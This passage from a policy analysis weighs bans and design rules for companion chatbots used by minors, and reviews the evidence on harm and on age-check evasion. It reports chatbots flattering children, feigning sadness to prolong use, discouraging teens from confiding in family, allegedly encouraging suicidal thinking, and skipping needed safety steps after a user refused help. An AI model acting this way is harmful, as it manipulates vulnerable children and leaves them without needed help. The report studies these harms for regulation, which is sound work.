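The law also regulates the chatbot itself. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, lists several default settings for children that only a parent can change, including time limits, notifications turned off and limits on memory. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against sexual material, romantic role-play, excessive praise and manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family. A company that took reasonable measures would not automatically be liable just because its chatbot once flattered a child, whereas New York's text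 has no such defence.

For a general-purpose chatbot, California's approach is more workable. Auditors can test the chatbot repeatedly and measure how often it fails, and the company can then improve it. But the approach depends on the quality of the assessment. A company that pays for its own audit has some influence over the result, and a well-documented Pip could stay on the market even if most of its young users were worse off. OpenAI backed the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and industry support may be a sign of this weakness or simply of a sensible compromise.

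Newsom did sign one category ban that day, a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reported that New York has a five-year moratorium on AI toys while a task force studies their effects on development. AI toys are much easier to define than companion chatbots, and banning them does not stop children from using a chatbot to study.

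### Objections to the bans and the sponsors' replies

The EFF argues that the GUARD Act defines a companion so ambiguously that cautious companies would block young people from other tools as well. It also objects that parents could not consent on a child's behalf and that users could not appeal an incorrect age check. The committee version of the bill still doesn't provide for either.

The second objection is privacy. Adults would have to prove their age before using a companion, and someone who wants to talk about abuse or sexuality may be especially reluctant to hand over an identity document. Both texts limit how long companies can keep the data. New York's also guarantees a way to avoid government identification or remain anonymous, while the GUARD Act only allows companies to use alternatives. These protections matter less if teenagers can easily get round the checks.

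A category ban would also remove any beneficial uses along with the harmful ones. A shy teenager might use a companion to practise conversation, and a well-run one might persuade a lonely child to talk to a parent. New York's law keeps some of these uses, though its limits on personal questions and memory would make such a chatbot less helpful.

The sponsors have answered objections mainly by pointing to children who died. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, acknowledged strong opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. But he argued that legislators had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

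This explains why legislators wanted to act quickly, but not why they needed to forbid flattery or opinions. The sponsor's memo gives a better reason for restricting simulated feelings. According to Brinsa, it describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users abandon them, which exploits a child's attachment to prolong use. Disclosure would do little to prevent this, because a child can know that a character is artificial and still feel guilty about leaving it. New York had already tried disclosure in its 2025 budget, which, according to a New York State Senate document, required companion chatbots to remind users at least once a day, and again in chats lasting more than three hours, that they were not talking to a human.

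The GUARD Act's sponsors redrafted the bill to address some of the criticism. They dropped age checks for chatbots that are not companions and barred the federal attorney general from using the Act to impose other duties on AI companies. Dropping those age checks was a substantial concession on privacy, but it matters less if the new definition of a companion covers most general-purpose chatbots.

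### Could a federal agency ban them?

Congress may not need to pass a new law, because two federal agencies already have relevant powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. To call a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

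For Pip, the second finding would be the easiest, since a fifteen-year-old can hardly be expected to resist a product built to create attachment. The first would be harder, because the FTC said in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, though risks to health and safety could be. Evidence of self-harm would therefore count for much more than evidence of dependence or loneliness. The FTC would also have to weigh the harm against any benefits to young users.

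The FTC can take one company to court or make a rule for a whole industry. To make a rule, it must have evidence that the unfair practice is prevalent and follow a slow procedure that includes hearings. Making a rule also carries political risk. In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to young children, and in 1980 Congress responded by taking away its power to restrict such advertising on grounds of unfairness.

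Cases against individual companies are more realistic. In 2024 the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app, settled with the FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors and agreed to stop offering the app to under-18s. The settlement effectively banned the app for minors, but it applied to one company that authorities had accused of specific misconduct, including sending users fake messages. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they measured and limited their companion chatbots' effects on children. The FTC issued these orders as part of a study, so it did not have to find that any practice was unfair.

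The Consumer Product Safety Commission's power is more like ESMA's, because it can ban a whole type of product. To do so, it must find that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury, that no feasible safety standard would be enough, that the ban's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would work. It used this power to ban lead paint in 1977.

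The commission would find it very hard to use the power against Pip. The statute applies to an "article", which certainly includes a talking teddy bear but may not include an app. It defines risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, so a child's unhealthy attachment would not qualify unless it led to one of these. And if the independent audits and parental controls in California's law turn out to work, the commission could not easily argue that no feasible standard would.

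### The First Amendment

Any American ban will also have to survive a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech and a companion chatbot produces almost nothing but words. The EU's binary options ban did not face this problem because a binary option, such as a contract that pays €180 if gold rises, is a financial transaction.

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a state ban on selling sexual magazines to under-17s, although adults could buy them legally. A rule against sexual role-play between chatbots and children could rest on that decision, at least for material that is obscene by the standard for minors.

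Most of what companion chatbots do is not sexual, so *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is a more serious obstacle. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, and the Court struck down the law. It held that the government cannot create a new category of unprotected speech just for children, so California had to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the law served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. The state's studies found a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. The effects were also small and similar to those of other media that the state did not restrict.

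California argued that games were different because they are interactive. The majority did not accept this, noting that some storybooks had long let readers choose what happened. But a companion is more interactive than a game sold in 2011, which did not use its player's name or send messages when the player stayed away. Two justices, Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts, warned against assuming that new technology is just like the old. They agreed to strike down the law only because it was too vague. Opponents could make the same objection to New York's ban on flattery, which does not define the term.

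Age checks raise a separate question because they burden adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that is easier for the government to meet, because states may keep minors away from such material and an age check is an ordinary way to do so. That reasoning fits companion chatbots poorly, because minors have a right to most conversations with them. In August 2025 the Court declined to block Mississippi's age checks for social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

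All this matters less if a chatbot's output is not speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using Character.AI. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court ruled on either point.

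The argument against protection is that no person chooses the chatbot's words or intends to express anything by them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a platform's decisions might have weaker protection if it left them to an AI system. The argument for protection relies on the rights of developers and users, not the chatbot. Developers decide what kind of character it will be, and users have a right to receive information. The Florida judge accepted that Character.AI's maker could invoke its users' rights. Users' rights seem the stronger basis for a challenge, since they would apply even if nobody at the company could have predicted what the chatbot would say.

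If courts treat the output as speech, they could still uphold parts of New York's law. A limit on how long a chatbot keeps personal information, or on notifications like those in California's law, regulates how the product works more than what it expresses. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's restrictions on personalised social media feeds for minors stand while a challenge continued. The bans on opinions and flattery are more vulnerable because they depend directly on the content of the chatbot's output. New York's law has a severability clause, so a court could strike down these bans and keep the rest.

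The GUARD Act has such a clause too, but it would help less, because the whole ban depends on the definition of an AI companion. To defend the ban under strict scrutiny, the government would have to prove that companions cause serious harm to minors and that milder rules, such as California's, would not prevent it. The bill's five brief findings would not prove either point.

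## How strong is the evidence that companion chatbots harm minors?

The GUARD Act's findings cite no research. Researchers have surveyed young people, tested chatbots with simulated teenagers and run experiments on chatbot users, but very little of this work measures harm to minors. The main studies that track changes in well-being had adult participants, and the surveys that include minors mostly record what they do or how they feel at one moment.

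### Surveys of young people

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The sample was more than 16,000 according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) and 15,925 according to *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper article. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

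The survey cannot show that chatbots caused the loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to try one. Suppose 100 of 200 teenagers are lonely, and 40 of the lonely ones and 20 of the others download a companion chatbot. Two thirds of the chatbot's users are then lonely (40 of 60), compared with 43% of the other teenagers (60 of 140), even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. A third factor, such as moving to a new school, could also make a teenager both lonely and curious about chatbots. Gallup's researchers said their findings could not separate these explanations.

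Vulnerable teenagers seem more drawn to companions. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, found that chatbots with a warm, relational style appealed especially to those who were socially and emotionally vulnerable. This would explain at least part of the link with loneliness, but a harmful product does more damage if it attracts the children least able to cope with it.

An international study linked young people's well-being more strongly with safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than with online habits, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). In a survey that did not adjust for these differences, the effects of an unsafe home could be mistaken for effects of a chatbot.

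Surveys are better at measuring how many children use chatbots than whether chatbots harm them. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. Nearly half of teenagers used one at least weekly. These figures combine homework assistants with romantic companions, so they show how many children a broad ban would affect but don't show how many use companions.

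Some children clearly use chatbots for emotional support. Most of the children in Common Sense Media's data said they used chatbots for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious (Chatterjee, 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*). In a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, but 68% said it was easy to talk to friends and 61% to parents (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*). Many respondents may therefore talk to chatbots as well as people, rather than instead of them.

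### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to use a chatbot by testing every chatbot with the same simulated teenagers. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An AI model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 in scenarios based on 106 clinician-written cases. A second model graded the conversations against 22 safety criteria.

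In half the conversations, the researchers used an extra instruction to tell the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first and avoid romance and emotional dependence.

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
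| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

These percentages count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of several versions of that scenario, so they are not the share of all replies that were harmful. In one set of matched conversations, the failure rate across all criteria was 19.9% when the simulated teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. Failures also included omissions, such as not asking a necessary follow-up question. The clinicians designed the scenarios to be risky, so the rates would probably be much lower in everyday conversations about homework and gossip.

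The grading is fairly reliable. The AI judge's grades matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of the items they checked, though most of these items concerned only whether a criterion applied. On 58 judgments about the replies, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. No adolescents checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic.

The test is good evidence that chatbots can behave dangerously with a teenager in trouble. Without the extra instruction, emotional-dependence failures were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. The researchers also read the reasoning that some chatbots saved before replying. When a chatbot identified a risk but chose to skip or postpone a necessary step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had refused help.

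But these results don't make a strong case for a category ban. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whereas the losses at binary options firms were much more uniform. Adding a single paragraph of instructions also removed most of the emotional-dependence failures, although many of those replies then met the criterion only in part. The large differences between sellers and the improvement from a design change give regulators a good reason to try design rules first.

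The 18 systems were also general-purpose chatbots. Apps built for romance or friendship might do worse, but the test did not include them. Nor did it measure how a bad reply affects a real teenager.

### Experiments on chatbot users

Randomised trials decide by chance who uses the chatbot, so lonely people choosing to use it can't skew the results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend 21 days either chatting daily with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, and at a follow-up four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

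This trial is the closest thing to a direct test of a companion, and it counts against the claim that companions are always addictive. But it was small, and if its two groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Smaller effects would still matter if millions of people used companions. The trial also lasted only three weeks, and many teenagers use an app for much longer.

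OpenAI and MIT ran a larger trial, with 981 adults over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reported that loneliness fell slightly (a coefficient of −0.02), but participants socialised slightly less (−0.02) and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10).

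The trial randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot, which allowed a fair comparison between them. It had no group without a chatbot, so the changes over the month could have had other causes, such as holidays. The rise in emotional dependence on chatbots is harder to explain this way, since a holiday would not obviously increase it.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (−0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16). The 14-day group also met more people and spent more time socialising.

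This result complicates the case for banning companions. About 84% of the participants used AI mainly for productivity, and some replaced it by asking other people for help. If ordinary assistants reduce human contact, a law that bans Pip but allows a homework assistant would address only part of the problem. The experiment did not examine minors separately, however, and a teenager who stops using a chatbot might ask a classmate for help or might open TikTok.

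### Studies that followed users for a year

Trials lasting a few weeks cannot detect slow changes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app with many user-made characters, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. All were adults, aged 18 to 90 at the start.

People who used the app more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers estimated the effect along this route by multiplying the two links, which are in standard deviations:

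−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

By this route, a user whose interaction was one standard deviation more intense would therefore have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The remaining direct link was −0.06 and not statistically significant. Even if the direct link is real, the two add up to about −0.08, which is small for an average user, though a few users could still suffer badly.

The study is weaker evidence about cause than its duration suggests. Time with other people was supposed to link chatbot use to well-being, but the study measured it only in the second survey, at the same time as the other two. Someone who felt low could have withdrawn from friends first and used Character.AI more as a result. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for known differences between those who returned and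 those who didn't, but there may be others.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, it found that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that using them for company may then make people lonelier. If so, the loneliness in Gallup's survey could be partly a cause of chatbot use and partly an effect of it.

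These results may not hold for adolescents. Adolescents are still learning how to form relationships, so a companion chatbot might affect them more than it affects adults. But school requires them to see classmates most days, which might protect them from isolation. Only a study of adolescents could settle the question.

### Evidence of benefits

The evidence that companions help minors is no stronger than the evidence that they harm them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and described companions as an always-available place to disclose feelings, find support, explore identity and rehearse relationships. It also examined overreliance. People who post on Reddit about their companions are probably not typical users, and readers cannot verify their ages.

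ITIF argues that companions can act as tutors, coaches or therapists in a lower-pressure setting than real life. This claim needs evidence that young people do better with a companion than without one, and ITIF offers none. ITIF also argues that most young people treat companions as tools rather than friends. Gallup's results fit this claim, since twice as many young people had asked AI for advice as had used it for companionship.

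Children also don't seem especially fond of chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users in Common Sense Media's survey said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other kind of screen media in the survey. This may mean that children get little from AI, or that they use it for homework.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious evidence concerns children who died. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that the app had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship with a character and had failed to protect him. The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, made similar claims in 2025 about her suicide. Character.AI has since stopped minors from having open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it settled these and other families' suits.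 The settlements do not establish whether the product caused any of the deaths.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly accurate, because a chatbot that recommends a helpline can still do damage in other messages.

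State governments then sued too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks (ABA Journal, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts.

Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and would continue to improve them. It said that teenagers spend on average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage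 users use it for learning, information or productivity.

These allegations are unproven, but the 15-minute average does not disprove them, because a small number of teenagers could spend hours a day on ChatGPT without raising the average much. The states are also suing under consumer protection laws, which mainly concern deceptive or unfair practices. They could win by proving that OpenAI misled parents, without showing how many children ChatGPT harmed.

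The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The safeguards would change ChatGPT but leave it on sale. The suits are also about a general-purpose chatbot, so even a complete victory would not show that companion chatbots are dangerous as a category.

A death can still be strong evidence about one product. Chat records may show what a child confided and how the chatbot responded, which is much more informative than a correlation in a survey. But we can't tell from individual cases how often a product causes harm. Suppose ten million teenagers use companions, and 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. About 500 users would die each year even if companions had no effect. If companions raised the risk by 10%, about 550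 would die, and nobody could identify the additional 50 just by counting cases. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 22 in either direction.

Lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to use companion chatbots, so users' risk of harm would be above average even without the chatbots. Researchers would have to separate that existing risk from the effect of the product.

### The binary options test

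ESMA's case against binary options had four parts that a regulator could look for in any product. Companion chatbots for minors do not currently meet any of them fully.

| Part of the case | Binary options | Companion chatbots for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harm rate | 74% to 85% of accounts lost money | Not met, as no comparable figure exists |
| Mechanism built into the product | The price gave the average buyer a loss | Partly met, but it depends on the design |
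| No compensating use | None that ESMA accepted, apart from speculation | Not met, although the benefits are uncertain |
| Milder rules tried first | Warnings and national rules from 2013 | Partly met, as the main rules start in 2027 |

Companion chatbots could plausibly harm minors because a company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to make its chatbot flatter them or make them feel guilty about leaving. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies of such behaviour. But a binary options firm profited directly from its clients' losses, while an hour with Pip may be good for the teenager, bad for them or neither. A company could also charge a flat monthly fee and design Pip to end conversations at bedtime.

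Lost human contact may be harder to prevent through design, because a teenager cannot spend the same hour with a companion chatbot and with a friend. Books and video games also take time away from friends, so a regulator would have to show that companion chatbots displace more contact, or more valuable contact, than other pastimes do.

The design of companion chatbots does not rule out benefits that could offset their harms. A shy teenager, for example, might learn something by practising a conversation with one. Binary options were easier to judge, because ESMA could work out from the fixed payment that they were poor protection against losses. The lack of good evidence for benefits weakens the case for leaving companions alone, but it does not prove that they have no use.

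New York already has a disclosure rule, but its feature ban and California's audits do not start until 2027. OpenAI did not introduce a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls until August 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). ITIF would prefer parental controls and more information about the kinds of conversation a companion might have.

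Legislators do not have to wait for every milder rule to fail before they ban a product. ESMA did not wait before it banned binary options, but it had calculated that the average buyer would still lose money under milder rules. Nobody has a similar reason to expect New York's restrictions on Pip to fail.

### What data firms would have to provide

A binary options firm could calculate its harm rate from each client's profit or loss. A company that makes a companion chatbot has detailed records of use, but it usually doesn't know whether a user has become lonelier or stopped seeing friends. Researchers given those records would still need to collect data on these outcomes.

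For a representative sample of users under 18, a regulator would need at least:

- the user's age, how the company established it, and when the account opened and closed;
- minutes of use each day, including late at night, and the notifications the app sent;
- the share of conversations that involved companionship, romance or distress;
- how often the user showed signs of a crisis, and how the chatbot responded;
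- which version of the chatbot and which safety settings were in use at the time.

Researchers would then have to measure loneliness, dependence, sleep and time with friends at the start and after six and twelve months, with consent from the teenagers and their parents. The OpenAI and MIT trial shows that part of this is possible. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants explicitly agreed to let researchers analyse their individual data and completed standard questionnaires on loneliness, socialising and dependence.

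The study would also need a comparison group of similar teenagers who did not use companion chatbots, because teenagers can become lonelier without them. ESMA did not need such a group, because someone who never trades binary options loses nothing on them. If 30% of Pip's users became much lonelier over a year, compared with 26% of similar non-users, the figure to compare with ESMA's would be the difference of 4 percentage points, not 30%.

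The study size needed depends on the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,600 teenagers in each group. To have the same chance of detecting whether companions raised hospital treatment for self-harm from 4 to 5 cases per 1,000 teenagers a year, they would need about 70,000 in each group, which is realistic only if companies and health services link their records. There are probably enough users for such a study, since English-language companion apps have about 68 million monthly users of all ages worldwide, according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025).

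New York's law offers a less expensive way to test for harm. Researchers could compare changes among teenagers there with changes among teenagers in a state without similar restrictions, as Heimer and Simsek's method did for the American leverage cap. They would need measurements from before January 2027, and the results would show the effect of removing companion features rather than of a complete ban.

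### Should rare, severe harm need less proof?

ESMA's case against binary options concerned common losses of a few hundred euros. A death is far worse, so it may seem wrong to require the same kind of evidence for companion chatbots.

One argument for a lower threshold relies on average cost. Suppose a government is willing to spend €5 million to prevent one death. A product that killed one user in 10,000 each year would have an average cost of €500 per user, about the same as ESMA's estimate of the average loss on a binary options account. The product would be about as harmful as binary options by this measure, but a regulator that looked only for harm to most users would miss it because 99.99% of users would survive each year.

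A study with 140,000 teenagers would take years, and any child's death in the meantime would be irreversible, whereas a defrauded investor can sometimes recover money. If a ban turns out to be a mistake, the government can repeal it, and teenagers will have lost some entertainment and perhaps some comfort. Children are also less able than adults to judge the risk.

The opposing argument is that the severity of a harm does not show how likely it is. At one death per million users, the same calculation gives an average cost of €5, and the existing evidence cannot distinguish between the two rates or rule out zero. Some users of almost any product used by millions of teenagers will die, so a regulator that accepted individual tragedies as sufficient proof could ban nearly all such products. A ban could also lead to deaths if companions persuade some teenagers to get help for suicidal thoughts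 they would tell nobody else about.

Severity is a good reason to act on a smaller or less certain effect, but a regulator still needs some evidence that the product increases the risk. The evidence also affects which rule makes sense. In the SAFE-Teen test, general-purpose chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk about half the time, even when instructed to protect teenagers. A rule requiring chatbots to pass such tests would address that danger directly and cover the homework assistant a teenager might turn to after losing Pip.

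## How age-based bans are evaded

A company that has to keep minors out must first work out which users are minors. It has four main alternatives to trusting a typed date of birth.

### Four ways to check age

A company can ask for an identity document. A genuine passport gives an exact date of birth, so this method works as well for a 17-year-old as for a 40-year-old. But a user may show an older sibling's passport, and some adults have no identity document or don't want to show one to a chatbot company.

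Software can also estimate age from a picture of the user's face. This takes seconds and requires no document, but the estimate is often wrong by a year or more.

The third method is to infer age from behaviour, such as the subjects a user discusses. The user doesn't have to do anything extra, but the company can identify a child only after observing them use the product. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found in its compliance report *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) that some platforms' models seemed to take months to flag an account with high confidence.

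App stores and devices can pass a device owner's age to apps. Apple, for example, lets apps request the age range associated with a device. This saves each app from running its own check, but a child may be using a tablet registered to a parent. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) compares this to an adult buying alcohol for a child and notes that no form of age assurance prevents it. Such workarounds are likely to persist, which limits how well any method can perform.

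### Errors near the age limit

NIST, the U.S. government's standards institute, tests many companies' software for estimating age from a face. It measures false passes, where the software judges someone below the age limit to be above it, and false blocks, where it judges someone above the limit to be below it.

In October 2024, Yoti's age estimation software had the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 2.4 years. A child who has just turned 15 would then pass as 16 about 34% of the time, and one who has just turned 13 about 10% of the time.

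Newer software makes smaller errors, but a face looks much the same just before and just after a sixteenth birthday. A company can reduce false passes by setting the software's threshold well above the legal age. NIST's Challenge 25 test measures how often people of about 17 pass as 25 or older. The lowest rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But a company using this threshold would have to ask most customers aged 18 to 24 for further proof of age.

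An earlier photograph of the same person at a known age can also make age estimates more accurate. In 2025 NIST reported that adding one reduced a system's average error from 3.02 to 1.99 years. But a company would have to obtain and store these photographs, which many users would dislike.

Suppose a million people ask Pip's maker for an adult account, and 200,000 of them are minors. The error rates below are invented.

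| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | 10% | 2% |
| False-block rate | 5% | 30% |
| Minors let in | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Adults shut out | 40,000 | 240,000 |

The lenient check's error rate for adults is half its rate for minors, but there are four times as many adults, so it blocks twice as many adults as it admits minors. The strict check keeps out another 16,000 minors but blocks another 200,000 adults, who must prove their age another way or give up.

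The table assumes that everyone tries once. If each attempt by a minor had an independent 10% chance of success, the share who passed within five attempts would be:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Within ten attempts, 65% would pass, or about 130,000 minors. This exaggerates the problem, because a face that looks 14 on the first attempt will usually look 14 on the second. Even so, limiting attempts matters. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five.

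### Character.AI's exclusion of minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would limit these users to two hours of chat a day at first and then lower the limit. The change removed only the chats, which were the companion part of the product. Minors could keep their accounts, and the company planned to let them make videos, stories and streams with characters.

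Character.AI uses its own model to estimate a user's age, partly from the kinds of characters they choose, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It also planned to use outside services such as Persona and, if those were not enough, facial recognition and government identification (TechBriefly, 2025).

Under this arrangement, most adults don't have to show a document, but it depends on the first layer picking out the right people. A fifteen-year-old who prefers characters popular with adults might never face a second check, while an adult who likes school stories might have to show a passport. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the decision, but that the plan immediately raised questions about how the checks would work.

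A company's records give little indication of where its young users went. They could have moved to another companion app, confided in a general-purpose chatbot, spent more time with friends or passed as adults on Character.AI. The last group would be recorded as adults, so a fall in known minors could mean that minors had left or that the checks had missed them. Finding out requires surveying young people, which Australia has done for a different product.

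### What changed under Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, initially focused on ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Children and parents face no penalties, and children may still watch whatever a platform shows without a login.

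Platforms in Australia had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. Some of these accounts were unused, and one child may have had several. Meta alone removed 1.536 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in the law's first year, according to Telecompaper's *Meta removes 1.5 million under-16 accounts in Australia*.

Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and about three months afterwards.

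| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used any restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used YouTube | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Used TikTok | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Used Snapchat | 31.5% | 27.9% |

Usage figures understate the law's effect, because many children watch YouTube without an account, which is legal. Account ownership is a fairer measure, but it fell only modestly. About 13% of the children had an account before the law but no longer had one afterwards. Most of that group kept using a restricted platform without an account, and only 3% of all the children had both lost their accounts and stopped using the restricted platforms.

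Parents reported a larger fall. When eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in January and February, the share who said their child had an account had dropped from 49.7% to 31.3%. The difference may partly reflect the different age ranges, but some parents may also have been mistaken. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the law took effect. Some children may have become more secretive, and some parents may have assumed the platforms had dealt with the problem.

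Independent researchers also found little change. In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. They also compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16, who should be similar except that the law applies only to the younger group, and found no clear difference in daily use or time spent.

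The law may still have had an effect. The researchers chose a sample size that could reliably detect a 45-percentage-point difference in daily use, so they could easily have missed one of 10 or 15 points. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law reduced daily use by 18 percentage points. But the two groups might have diverged anyway, and the sample was concentrated in New South Wales, as BMJ Group noted.

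Industry data show lower levels of use than eSafety's survey does, but both show that many children remained on the platforms. In February more than 20% of 13- to 15-year-olds were using TikTok and Snapchat, down from before the ban, according to Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026).

### How children kept their accounts

In the three-month survey, eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account how they had kept it. They could give more than one reason.

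| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another method, such as someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
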